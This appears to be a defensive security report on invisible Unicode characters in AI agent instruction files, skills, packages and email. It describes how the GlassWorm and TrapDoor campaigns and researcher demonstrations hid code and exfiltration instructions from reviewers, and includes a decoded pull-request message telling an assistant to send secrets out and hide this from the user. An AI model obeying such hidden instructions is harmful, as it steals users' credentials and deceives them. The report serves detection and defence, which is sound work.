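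The vendors had a point about the generated page, because the script was visible there and a developer who read the code could have removed it. Karliner responds that people tend to trust suggestions from automated tools and check them too little. The vendors' argument is weaker for the rules file, because users can't review an instruction they can't see. Pillar found that the characters were also invisible when a maintainer reviewed a pull request on GitHub. A careful developer might therefore delete the script from one page but keep the rules file, which would cause the agent to add the script to the next page.

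On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing warnings on its website about hidden Unicode text. GitHub also says it tries to remove text hidden with Unicode or HTML tags before passing context to Copilot's coding agent, so that the agent gets only what maintainers can see. GitHub's current documentation describes this as a filter for user input and mentions issues and comments, so it may not clean an instruction file already in the repository.

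The following year, Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, first tested a small skill of his own. Its hidden text told the agent to print a phrase and use its command-line tool, and the agent did both. In the test mentioned earlier, he then added hidden text to a copy of OpenAI's security-best-practices skill. This text told the agent to begin its reply with the same phrase and then download and run a script from a website. Claude Code followed the instructions.

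Rehberger had switched on automatic approval for shell commands. Without it, Claude Code would normally have asked before running the command, giving the user a chance to notice the download. Users may still see an action even when hidden text conceals the reason for it. Automatic approval removes this check, as does the "don't ask again" setting in the PowerPoint test by Schmotz and colleagues.

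He also made the attack work in GitHub Copilot running a Claude 4.5 model. His post explains where OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI keep their skills but does not report an attack on either.

Claude Code followed the hidden instructions in Rehberger's demonstration, but when he repeated it about a week later, on 10 February 2026, it consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic had added a defence deliberately or the change was accidental. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, had no such protection for skills when he checked at around the same time. Test results therefore need to specify the product and date as well as the model.

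Karliner and Rehberger showed that these attacks could work on particular products with particular settings, but they did not report how many attempts failed, so their demonstrations cannot be used to estimate a success rate. That requires repeated trials such as Graves's. Neither kind of test measures how often real attackers use the method, because the researchers wrote all the hidden text themselves.

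The demonstrations also don't show that invisible text influences a model more than visible text does. In a 2025 Embrace The Red post on Copilot, one sneaky line in the instruction file was enough to make the assistant add a backdoor to a Go program. The advantage of invisible characters is that they get past human reviewers.

### Hidden comments in skills

An attacker can also hide instructions without invisible characters, by putting them in HTML comments. Reviewers who view a Markdown file as a formatted page don't see the comments, but a model that receives the raw file receives them as well.

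In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a malicious comment to the end of an ordinary skill and asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. The comment contained instructions to list environment variables (settings that often include passwords), read files containing credentials and send data to an outside server. Both models asked for the code or its location when the skill was clean, but each proposed at least one of the malicious actions when the comment was present.

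The result is a yes or no for each model on a single task, so it gives no success rate. Wang and colleagues also didn't carry out the actions. They counted an attack as successful if the output named one of three sensitive tools, and they argue that some systems could treat even a mention as a request to run the tool. The attack failed on both models when a short addition to the system prompt told them to treat skills as untrusted, not to read or send sensitive data without the user's permission, and to report suspicious hidden instructions. Both models replied that they would ignore the hidden instructions.

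SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that Omer Mayraz of Legit Security used hidden comments to control GitHub Copilot Chat's responses. He combined this with a way around one of GitHub's browser protections, which let him extract access keys and details of undisclosed software flaws from private repositories.

Comments and invisible characters need different checks. A comment consists of ordinary letters, so the model can read it without decoding and a scan for invisible characters won't find it. Anyone who opens the raw file can see the comment, but many editors don't display tag characters. Claude Code strips block-level comments from CLAUDE.md, which would remove an instruction hidden in one but leave tag characters in the file's text.

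### When hidden text has no effect

A reviewer who decodes a suspicious instruction may want to run the skill in an isolated environment to see whether the agent misbehaves. Misbehavior is an important finding, but the reviewer learns much less if nothing happens. A filter may have removed the characters, the model may have refused on that occasion, or the agent may never have opened the file.

That last possibility is common in tests of malicious skills. *SkillHarm* (2026), which studies skill attacks in general rather than invisible characters, found that many apparent attack failures happened because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had the lowest attack success rate of the agents tested, but its rate rose by up to 32.1% when the researchers counted only runs in which it engaged with the file. They also warn that an agent may recognise a malicious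 instruction in SKILL.md and still run a script with the same purpose. A reviewer should therefore check that the agent read the suspicious text, and should inspect the scripts separately.

Hidden text is evidence of its writer's intent even when an agent doesn't obey it. Careless copying is very unlikely to produce a sentence in tag characters that tells an agent to download and run a script. Claude Code obeyed the instruction in Rehberger's skill in one week and refused it in another, but the instruction's purpose was the same. An investigator should treat a failed instruction as seriously as a successful one, and keep the file unchanged.

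Some people hide instructions for a model without meaning harm. According to Aiersilan and colleagues, the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, announced that they would put hidden watermarks in material for reviewers to catch those who pasted it into a chatbot. The list of references in Karliner's post about the Rules File Backdoor contains a prank written in tag characters, which instructs any model that reads it to print a row of emoji and add a joke about getting hacked. Both examples are deliberate, but neither instructs a model to steal data or damage a program. A reviewer who finds a hidden instruction in a skill therefore has to check what it would make a model do and whether the skill's stated purpose could explain it.

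## Attacks found in the wild

In the GlassWorm campaign, which dates back to March 2025, criminals used invisible Unicode characters to hide code for a JavaScript interpreter to run. In TrapDoor, which began in May 2026, attackers used them to hide instructions for AI coding assistants. There is good evidence that GlassWorm's hidden code worked, but almost none that any assistant followed TrapDoor's instructions.

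### GlassWorm in packages and editor extensions

*Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) dates the first known cases to March 2025, when the security company Aikido found invisible characters in malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. In October 2025 the attackers used three compiled decoder programs that had first appeared on 23 March on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. Endor Labs suspects that the attackers reused existing tools, and reports that no engine flagged the decoders until 22 October. The engines may have ignored them because a decoder only converts characters into bytes, which is harmless by itself.

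The campaign became widely known that October, when Koi Security reported it in extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Most of the extensions were on Open VSX, an open-source alternative to Microsoft's marketplace. Koi said it had never seen invisible code used in a real attack, although the npm packages Aikido had found were seven months older.

iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* counted seven compromised extensions on 17 October, with more than 10,700 downloads. Koi's list grew to 13 extensions on Open VSX and one on Microsoft's marketplace, and Endor Labs gives a total of more than 35,000 downloads. The higher figures are probably later counts of a growing attack. Neither total is a number of infected machines, because one person may download several versions and automated systems download extensions too.

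One of the compromised extensions, Recoil, was a colour theme. A theme needs little more than a list of colours, but Endor Labs found a program in this one that worked in stages:

1. When VS Code starts the extension, a visible script launches the hidden part. It then waits about two days before launching it again.
2. The script chooses a decoder to suit the computer. The decoders for Windows and Linux are compiled programs, while the one for macOS is readable JavaScript.
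3. The decoder converts the 6,492 variation selectors into Base64, a common way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols.
4. The script converts the Base64 into roughly 4,900 bytes of JavaScript and runs it.
5. The new program checks a wallet on the Solana blockchain about every ten seconds, looking for a transaction note that contains a server's address. It downloads the next stage from that server.

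The Base64 layer would confuse a reviewer who decoded only the selectors. The first four selectors decode to "dmFy", which looks like gibberish until Base64 decoding turns it into "var", the JavaScript keyword for declaring a variable.

Later stages stole logins for GitHub, npm and Open VSX, searched for cryptocurrency wallets and gave the attackers remote control of the computer. Koi says the attackers used the stolen logins to publish infected versions of other people's extensions and packages. A malicious update could therefore come from a genuine maintainer's account. Techzine reports that Open VSX responded by scanning extensions when developers publish them.

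### GlassWorm in GitHub repositories

Aikido discovered on 31 October 2025 that the attackers had turned to GitHub repositories. A much larger wave followed in March 2026. Makari searched GitHub for the decoder and found it in at least 151 repositories, which the attackers seem to have compromised between 3 and 9 March. The true number is higher because many affected repositories had disappeared before the search. The victims included a repository from Wasmer and one from the organisation behind OpenCode, an AI coding agent. On 12 March the same technique appeared in two npm packages and a VS Code extension.

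In these repositories, a reviewer would have seen a short function and a line that called it with what looked like an empty string. The function converted each variation selector in the string back into a byte, discarded any other character and joined the bytes into text. The code then used JavaScript's eval command to run that text as a program.

Two details of this code look suspicious even in an editor that shows nothing between the quotation marks. The function contains the numerical limits of the variation selector ranges, which few programs need. The program also contains code to run a string that appears empty, and running an empty string would do nothing.

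The attackers surrounded this code with ordinary changes that a reviewer skimming the commit would have taken for routine maintenance. Makari found edits to documentation, new version numbers, small bug fixes and tidied code, all in the style of each project. Makari argues that nobody could have written more than 151 tailored changes by hand, and suggests that the attackers either used AI or adapted earlier commits and force-pushed them. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* put the AI explanation in its summary, but Makari offers no evidence that favours it. If the attackers copied a project's own earlier commits, the changes would match its style without AI.

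Some reports use the wrong name for the hidden characters. Makari calls them "PUA" characters, and Endor Labs at one point equates variation selectors with the Private Use Area. The Private Use Area (PUA) is a set of code points that Unicode leaves for people to define themselves, and icon fonts often use it. The decoder in Makari's post instead covers U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF, which are all variation selectors. A scanner that searched only the Private Use Area would miss GlassWorm and flag many harmless icons.

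Estimates of the March wave also differ in what they count. Aikido's 151 were matches for the invisible-character decoder. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* combines reports from several companies into a single campaign that compromised more than 430 GitHub projects, so its total should not be used as a count of projects with hidden characters. In October 2026, Boychenko's *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* reported two malicious VS Code themes from a group of extensions linked to GlassWorm, but a link to the campaign does not establish that an extension contains invisible characters.

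### TrapDoor and the instruction files it planted

The security company Socket discovered the TrapDoor campaign in May 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), Socket said the campaign targeted developers who work on cryptocurrency and AI. The attackers published malicious packages on npm, PyPI (the Python registry) and Crates.io (the Rust registry). They also sent pull requests to well-known AI projects.

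Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* reports that the shared program, trap-core.js, ran as soon as someone installed one of the npm packages that carried it. The program collected passwords, access keys and wallet data, and checked with Amazon's cloud service and GitHub whether the stolen credentials still worked. It then set up ways to keep running, including scheduled tasks and scripts that start whenever the developer uploads code.

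The package also wrote .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files with instructions hidden by zero-width characters. An assistant that followed them would run a supposed security scan and send the developer's secrets to the attackers. The hidden instructions were a backup, because trap-core.js had already searched the machine for the same kinds of secrets. They could restart the theft after the developer deleted the package, and they could reach colleagues if the developer committed the files to a shared project.

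The attackers also opened pull requests offering .cursorrules files to six projects: LangChain, LlamaIndex, MetaGPT, Langflow, browser-use and OpenHands. They described the change as documentation, with development standards and "build verification". If a maintainer merged one, anyone who cloned the project and opened it in Cursor would receive the instructions without having to install a package. GitHub displayed a warning that the files contained hidden or bidirectional text. Phoenix Security discusses a merge only as a possibility and doesn't name any project that accepted the change.

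The attackers left a plan on their own website that describes a "Universal AI Agent Extraction Framework" and lists harmless-sounding names for credential theft, such as security audits and wallet safety checks. But no report identifies an assistant that obeyed the hidden text. Commit's *TrapDoor Hit npm, PyPI, and Crates.io at Once* warns that AI assistants "read every character", which is true only in the sense that the characters may reach the model. The experiments by Graves showed that receiving the characters doesn't guarantee that a model can decode them.

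The encoding method is also unclear. Phoenix Security lists four code points, U+200B, U+200C, U+200D and U+FEFF, but doesn't say how they represented the instructions. The attackers might have used them as the digits of a code, or scattered them through readable words to defeat a keyword search. A code seems more likely, because scattering would have left the words visible to a person, and Phoenix Security and Commit both say that the files looked blank or harmless.

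### How many packages, and since when

Reports on TrapDoor give the same total of 34 malicious packages but differ on how many were in each registry. Phoenix Security and Commit count 21 on npm, 7 on PyPI and 6 on Crates.io. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by a language model, reports that GBHackers gives 17, 8 and 6. Those numbers add up to only 31, so the first set is almost certainly correct.

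The reported number of versions is also inconsistent. Most reports give 384, but Phoenix Security's summary lists 335 on npm, 10 on PyPI and 6 on Crates.io, a total of 351. Its detailed package list has 368 versions on npm, which makes the total 384, so the figure of 335 is apparently an error.

The Hacker News and Commit date the start of the campaign to the evening of 22 May, but Phoenix Security found an npm package from 19 May and lists ten more from the following two days. The earlier date is better supported, because Phoenix Security gives a first date for every package. However, 22 May is the more useful date for the hidden characters. According to Phoenix Security, the earlier packages stole credentials, and the attackers began planting instruction files on 22 May with the second group of npm packages.

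Few people seem to have installed the packages. Commit found between 21 and 42 downloads a week for the four npm packages it lists, and none for two PyPI packages. Socket's median detection time was five minutes and 27 seconds, according to Notebookcheck.

### A later pull request with a message that can be decoded

The pull request *Add Cursor IDE configuration for AI-assisted development* (2026) provides the detail that is missing for TrapDoor. The GitHub account saurabhparas submitted it on 17 June 2026, offering a .cursorrules file to SurfSense, an open-source project. The visible part of the file is 29 lines of ordinary advice on matters such as code style and testing. The second line looks empty but contains a long run of zero-width characters.

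The characters encode a message in binary. As in Graves's tests, U+200B stands for 0 and U+200C for 1, with eight digits to a letter. U+200D follows each letter as a separator, which a reviewer has to remove before decoding the rest. Each letter therefore takes nine invisible characters, or 27 bytes. The message tells the assistant to read files that typically hold passwords and access keys, send their contents to an outside server and hide this from the user. It describes the theft as a required security audit, much as TrapDoor called its own a security scan.

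CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews pull requests, first summarised this file as a set of project conventions and estimated that a review would take about two minutes. The summary gave no reason for concern, but the tool's line-by-line check then marked the second line as critical and called for its removal. The tool listed file corruption, an encoding error or malicious content as possible causes but did not decode the message. It also recommended adding more advice on testing to the same file.

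GitHub listed the pull request as open, not merged. Only the similar disguise connects it to TrapDoor, and the account's owner may not be responsible, since an attacker could have stolen the account.

The attack might not have worked even if the maintainer had accepted the file. Its visible sections cover coding conventions and don't explain how to decode the hidden text. Models in Graves's experiment seldom followed hidden instructions without such hints. Those models were older, and current coding agents may behave differently, but the results suggest that the file's author chose a code that many models would have trouble decoding.

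### Hidden code compared with hidden instructions

| | GlassWorm | TrapDoor |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden material | A JavaScript program | Instructions to collect and send secrets |
| Characters | Variation selectors | Zero-width characters |
| Intended reader | A JavaScript interpreter | An AI coding assistant |
| Means of decoding | A decoder supplied with the hidden text | None reported; apparently left to the model |
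| Visible signs | The decoder and the command that runs its output | An apparently blank or harmless file, and GitHub's warning |
| Evidence that the hidden text worked | Koi reports theft from infected machines | No known case of an assistant obeying |

Hidden code requires a decoder. The decoder works the same way on every machine, but investigators can search for it. Makari found 151 repositories this way, without inspecting every invisible character on GitHub. If a reviewer removes the decoder, the hidden program becomes a useless string.

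In the October extensions, a reviewer on Windows or Linux could have seen the decoder's file but not its source code. The file was still a clue, since a colour theme does not need compiled programs. An attacker could rewrite the decoder function so that a search like Makari's would miss it, but the command that runs the result would remain.

Hidden instructions don't need a decoder if the model can read the invisible characters directly. A search for suspicious functions or commands would find nothing in the June pull request, because the file isn't a program and its visible text is ordinary advice. A reviewer has to detect the invisible characters or notice something odd about the change, such as a stranger offering to configure the project's AI tools. Pillar Security had demonstrated this weakness more than a year before TrapDoor.

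Hidden instructions are less reliable for an attacker than hidden code like GlassWorm's, which ran whenever the extension started and the decoder worked. An instruction depends on how the model responds, and the agent may still have to ask the user before running a command. Tag characters might work better than binary encoded in zero-width characters against some models, but not where the provider deletes them.

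### Skills and email since the summer of 2026

The best-documented attacks on instruction files involve .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md, and there is still no comparable case in a SKILL.md file. When Rehberger scanned two skill collections in February 2026, he found no hidden instructions. Malicious skills have since become common, but attackers have many ways to write them that don't require invisible characters. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a large campaign that the security company Zenity uncovered in August. One skill instructed the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with an imitation.

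VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on a much larger collection of 35,878 skills. Its title confirms that attackers hide instructions in skills, but they can do this without invisible Unicode, for example by using the HTML comments that Wang and colleagues tested. The collection consists of skills that people submitted for analysis rather than a random sample, so a reviewer can't use its size to estimate how many ordinary skills contain hidden text.

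Attackers have also used invisible characters in email. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, September 2026) describes messages in which invisible characters break up words before a mail filter can examine them. The campaign used tag characters to split the financial terms in its bait and sent up to 2.37 million messages on a weekday, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026). A filter searching for one of these terms might miss it, even though a person still saw the whole word.

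These characters held no message for a model. If a skill similarly had tag characters in the middle of visible words, a reviewer who decoded them and found nothing readable might wrongly dismiss them. It would be better to remove the invisible characters and check whether the remaining words are ones a security scanner would look for.

Tag characters carried real instructions in a case from the following month. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent invoices for about $88,000 that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October. The attackers impersonated a cybersecurity company and pressured financial controllers with an expiring discount. Each message also contained instructions for any AI agent that might summarise it or act on it. The attackers wrote these instructions in tag characters and placed them in a section of the page with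 one-pixel white text and no height or width. This styling would hide the instructions even in a mail program that displayed tag characters as boxes.

### How these attacks came to light

Nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from companies that sell protection against them. Makari's post ends with an invitation to sign up for Aikido's scanner, and Phoenix Security and Commit both explain how their products would have caught TrapDoor. Other researchers can still check the technical findings by examining the same packages, as Endor Labs did with the extensions that Koi had reported. Claims about how new, sophisticated or widespread an attack is deserve more caution. Koi, for example, was surprised by a technique that Aikido already knew about.

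Many outlets report 34 TrapDoor packages, but those that cite Socket are repeating one count, so they do little to confirm it. Phoenix Security's list is a more useful check because a reader can add up its entries.

The reports also cover only detected attacks, and in most cases something other than the hidden characters led to the discovery. According to iTnews, Koi noticed GlassWorm when its system detected unusual behaviour in an extension called CodeJoy. Makari found the March repositories through their decoder. TrapDoor's packages ran theft software as soon as a developer installed them, which Socket's scanners could detect. These methods might all miss a hidden instruction in a private project's CLAUDE.md. The published cases therefore probably underrepresent, by an unknown amount, attacks that rely on hidden instructions alone.

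## Hidden characters that models and tools add without an attacker

Attackers put the invisible characters in GlassWorm's code and in the SurfSense pull request to hide something, but stray characters also get into files by accident. Language models sometimes write odd characters unprompted, coding tools alter files as they save them, and people paste in text that already contains stray characters. Most of these accidents leave single or repeated characters, which look different from a hidden sentence but are harder to distinguish from an attack that needs only one character in the right place.

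### Narrow spaces in ChatGPT's text

In April 2025, news spread that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were writing the narrow no-break space (U+202F) in place of some ordinary spaces. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* credits the discovery to Rumi Technologies, which saw the characters mainly in longer texts such as essays and thought they might be a watermark, a hidden sign of a text's origin. OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were only a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", training in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

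Rumi thought the placement was too systematic to be random, but it could come from a typesetting convention rather than a watermark. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* noticed that the examples were phrases such as "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion". A careful typesetter would use a no-break space in these phrases to keep both parts on one line, and a model could learn the convention from well-typeset text. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to mark text. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI had scrapped an earlier watermarking plan after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the product less if it added watermarks.

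The same character, U+202F, appeared again in the output of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Patrik, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, found it in table headers, headings and sometimes ordinary prose. Typesetting conventions can't explain all of these uses. Patrik also noted that OpenAI's tokenizer has a token for the character, so the model can produce it with a single unusual token choice. Another user avoided the problem by telling the model not to use the character. This suggests that the model was producing it, because such an instruction would not stop a chat application from changing the spaces afterwards.

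It is unclear whether OpenAI's newest models still do this. A new release can change small patterns in a model's output. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An investigator therefore needs to know the exact model version, because these patterns differ between ChatGPT models.

*Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text*, an August 2026 post on Daniel Miessler's website, describes a script that read the code point of every character in a sample of Claude's output. Every character was printable ASCII. A check like this can miss hidden characters that a model adds only occasionally or only in certain kinds of text.

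### Citation markers and changes made by coding tools

When a model draws on a file or web page, it may cite the source in an internal notation that the application is supposed to turn into a link. If this fails, the notation appears in the answer, and anyone who copies the answer copies it too. *Unexpected reference tokens appearing in assistant output*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, describes answers from GPT-5.2 that occasionally contained the word "filecite" and a numbered reference to a file when the agent had searched uploaded files. The markers seemed to become more frequent after the developer switched to GPT-5.4, then newly released.

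Another user explained that the model was ending its citations by repeating a special character that looked like a star, when it should have written one that looked like a recycling symbol. These are probably Private Use Area characters, which can look different or disappear in another font. A reviewer who finds one in a README should look for a leftover word such as "filecite" beside it.

Coding tools can also change a file after the model has finished writing. In *Windows — Agent tools (Write / StrReplace) save files as UTF-16 LE*, a Cursor user reports that the agent's code looked fine in the chat but failed to run because Cursor had saved it in UTF-16. This encoding stores the letter "i" as the bytes 69 00, whereas UTF-8 stores it as 69 alone. Programs that read the file as UTF-8 failed on the extra zero bytes. In *Codex VSCode*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent blames garbled accented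 letters on commands that the agent ran in PowerShell, a Windows command-line program. The commands converted files to an older encoding and back, which could also remove a byte order mark.

An editor can also remove characters. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* found that Claude tended to put unnecessary spaces on blank lines, but that JetBrains' editors deleted them when saving the file. A saved file may therefore differ from what the model wrote.

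Some faults appear only when a particular model runs in a particular product. *Claude Opus inserting spaces after decimals and after variable/property dots in Copilot* describes code in which "1.000" became "1. 000" when Claude Opus 4.5 ran inside GitHub Copilot, but not on Claude's own website. *Copilot Web (Claude Family) injects invalid whitespace into code syntax* compares several models given identical prompts on Copilot's website. The Claude models all added the spaces, but the GPT, Gemini and Grok models did not. Together, the two reports suggest a problem in how Copilot handled Claude's output. The characters were ordinary spaces, which a scan for invisible characters would ignore, but comparing models and products in this way would also work for a zero-width character.

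None of these reports describes a coding agent that wrote zero-width characters, tag characters or long runs of variation selectors by itself. The model habits they document involve odd spaces and broken citations. The reports therefore don't support calling a long, varied run of invisible characters a quirk of the model.

### Pasted text, keyboards and test files

Zero-width characters often get into code when someone copies it. In a post titled *Documentation* on the forum for Playdate, a handheld game console, a developer complained that sample code from the official web pages wouldn't run. The pages had a zero-width space after every ellipsis, which people copied along with the code. The page source had the space as an HTML entity, which the browser turns into the character, so searching the source for the character itself would have found nothing.

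Copied characters can also pass through several programs before anyone notices them, so the program where a character causes trouble may not be the one that introduced it. In *Zero width space character (\u200b) causing issues with rendering and linking*, a user copied a web article into the writing app iA Writer on an iPad, highlighted parts of it, and noticed the problem only later, in the note-taking program Obsidian on a desktop computer.

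People also type unusual spaces by accident. On a Mac, Alt+Space produces a no-break space, according to *no irregular whitespace*, the documentation for a tool that checks code. deno_lint's *no-irregular-whitespace*, a similar rule for JavaScript, attributes irregular spaces to copying and mistaken keyboard shortcuts. It also bans the byte order mark, which some Windows editors add. Word processors insert no-break spaces automatically in some languages, such as French. A few programmers deliberately use zero-width spaces to control how names are sorted in a menu.

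Security tools need examples of the characters they detect, so their own files may set off a scanner. *invalid-character-zero-width-space / E2515* documents a rule in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The page's example of bad code includes a real zero-width space, and the page recommends writing the character as the visible escape code \u200B instead. Rehberger's scan of public skills found similar test cases. A reviewer can usually recognise a test case from its folder and the code around it, though an attacker could also label a payload as test data.

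### Invisible characters as deliberate marks

Some watermarks consist of invisible characters. In tests by Aiersilan and colleagues, tag characters usually survived copying but were usually lost when a model restated the text. A simple cleaning script would also delete them. *LexiMark* (2025) similarly criticizes a related method that replaces letters with look-alikes, because anyone can undo it by restoring the standard letters.

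These marks aren't very secret either. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) tested ten methods against six models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the marked text every time, but no model could extract the mark, even when given the method. A reviewer might therefore ask a model whether a file contains anything unusual, but should use a script to decode the characters.

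Anthropic's text watermark is a pattern in Claude's word choices. Anthropic says that it adds nothing to the text and that there are "no hidden characters". When several words would fit equally well, a model normally chooses between them with a random number. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's choice instead depends on a secret key and the few words before it. Anyone with the key can test whether a text follows the expected pattern. The mark is sparser in code, where a different word would often break the program, though comments leave more freedom. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Code among the products covered. Since the watermark reportedly adds no characters, it doesn't explain a zero-width character in a file that Claude Code wrote.

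But watermarks of this kind can give someone a reason to add invisible characters. The detector has to divide the text into tokens again, and a single zero-width space can change where the divisions fall. *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (2026) warns that this can scramble the signal, and cites earlier research in which an adaptive attack defeated every fixed defence, including deleting suspicious characters. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely. These claims are compatible if each inserted character disrupts only the choices near it. Someone trying to disguise AI-written text might therefore scatter many zero-width characters through it, which would be deliberate concealment but not an attack on an agent.

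C2PA, an industry standard for recording where content came from, can attach a signed record to plain text as a run of variation selectors, an encoding that resembles GlassWorm's. A long run of selectors may therefore be a provenance record rather than a payload. Constable and Hadley (2026) point out in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA's use of selectors breaks Unicode's rules for them, even though each character is valid.

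Such a run should still be rare in code. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the scheme, the standard reserves embedding with variation selectors for cases where no other method is feasible, and recommends another method for source code and configuration files. That method uses comments or a block at the top of the file, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, so a reader can see that a record is there. If a reviewer finds selectors in a source file, a C2PA tool can try to extract the record and check its signature. A genuine record doesn't need a decoder or eval command in the file.

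Anthropic has hidden marks in text too, but in the requests that Claude Code sent to the model. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) describes code in version 2.1.196 that altered the sentence beginning "Today's date is" in the system prompt. If a user had routed Claude Code through a server other than Anthropic's, the apostrophe took one of four similar-looking forms, depending on whether the server was on a list of known domains and whether its name contained a keyword for an AI lab such as DeepSeek. The hyphens in the date became slashes if the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi.

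Anthropic called this an "experiment" (Malwarebytes, *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic*, 2026). According to the security company Penligent, an Anthropic engineer said the experiment began in March 2026 to combat unauthorised reselling and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and that Anthropic planned to remove it on 1 July. The marks were visible characters and did not go into generated code. But Anthropic had not announced them, so a reviewer can't rule out deliberate marking just because a vendor's documentation doesn't mention it.

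Other vendors may add marks too. According to Search Engine Journal, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the same part of the European Union's code on marking AI content that Anthropic signed. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's marking efforts focused mainly on images and audio.

### Four explanations and a repeat test

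If a hidden character turns up in generated code, the first thing to check is whether the model wrote it. The reviewer should compare the file with the model's raw reply, which the agent's session log may contain. If the reply is clean, the character came from a tool, an editor or a person. If the reply contains it, there are four likely explanations:

| Explanation | Decoding the characters | Searching the model's inputs | Repeating the request without the suspect file |
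|---|---|---|---|
| Model habit | No message; usually one kind of character | No match needed | The character keeps appearing |
| Copying from an input | Whatever the source contained, often nothing | The same character beside the same text | It stops if the file was the source |
| Deliberate marking | An identifier, a signed record or nothing readable | Usually no match | It keeps appearing, even in unrelated requests |
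| Injection | Possibly an instruction or code | Perhaps a match, or an instruction to add the characters | It stops if the file was responsible |

The inputs include the user's request, instruction files, web pages, and the output of every tool the agent used. A reviewer can search them for the character's UTF-8 bytes, which are E2 80 AF for U+202F and E2 80 8B for U+200B. The search should also cover written forms such as \u200B and HTML entities, because a model may turn them into the real character. A match is the strongest evidence when the surrounding words match too. But a poisoned file might contain no matching bytes if it has a plain-English instruction to insert a certain character.

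The repeat test can detect that case. The reviewer gives the same model the same request several times, each in a fresh session and an isolated environment without real passwords. One set of runs includes the suspect file as found, a second uses a copy without its invisible characters, and a third omits the file. If the character appears only in the first set, the model is probably copying the hidden characters or following them. If it appears in the first two sets but not the third, the file's visible text is enough to produce it. If it appears in all three, the reviewer should look for a tendency of the model, a deliberate mark or another contaminated input. The reviewer can test a suspect tool the same way by comparing runs with it switched on and off.

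One run with the file and one without aren't enough to show whether the file causes a hidden character. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) warns that a model will likely write different code when it gets the same prompt twice, and that updates change its behaviour even at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness. Suppose a character appears in two of ten runs with the file and in none of ten without it. If the file made no difference, both cases would still fall among the runs with the file about 24% of the time. If the character appeared in eight of the ten runs with the file and in none without it, that chance would be about 1 in 2,800.

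Failing to reproduce the character is weaker evidence than reproducing it and doesn't clear the suspect file, especially if the file contains a readable hidden instruction. If a model adds the character to one reply in ten, ten clean runs in a row will happen about 35% of the time, and twenty about 12%. The vendor may also have updated the model since it wrote the file, much as Claude Code began refusing Rehberger's hidden instructions within about a week. A web page that the agent read may have changed, or a hidden instruction may apply only to certain projects or dates.

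## How editors, code hosts and scanners reveal hidden characters

Reviewers can make these comparisons only after they notice the character, and whether they notice it depends heavily on their software. Most defences in editors, code hosts and compilers date from the disclosure of Trojan Source in 2021, so they handle bidirectional controls best. They are less consistent with tag characters and variation selectors, which attackers have used since.

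### Visual Studio Code and its exceptions

VS Code has highlighted uncommon invisible characters by default since late 2021. It also highlights characters that people could confuse with ASCII ones, according to its release notes, *November 2021 (version 1.63)*. In Restricted Mode, which applies to folders the user hasn't marked as trusted, it highlights every non-ASCII character. The developers recommend that mode for reviewing source code because the normal highlighting can miss some attacks.

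Forgejo (2022), a program for hosting code, reuses this feature's list of characters to detect invisible characters. Its copy contains every zero-width character, tag character, variation selector and bidirectional control in the table at the start of this report, as well as the no-break spaces that ChatGPT sometimes writes.

But according to the 2021 release notes, VS Code does not highlight invisible characters in Markdown documents by default. This exception matters for skills because SKILL.md, CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are all Markdown files. The default may have changed since, so a reviewer should test it by opening a harmless .md file that contains one U+200B. If the character isn't highlighted, the reviewer can turn on "editor.unicodeHighlight.invisibleCharacters" for Markdown. The exception probably doesn't apply to a .cursorrules file, because it doesn't have the .md ending.

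Visual Studio Code's *February 2022 (version 1.65)* release added another exception to reduce false alarms. The editor no longer highlights an invisible character inside a word of non-ASCII letters if at least one of those letters doesn't look like an ASCII character. This avoids highlighting the joiners that Persian spelling requires, but it also means the editor doesn't highlight an unnecessary joiner in a Persian word.

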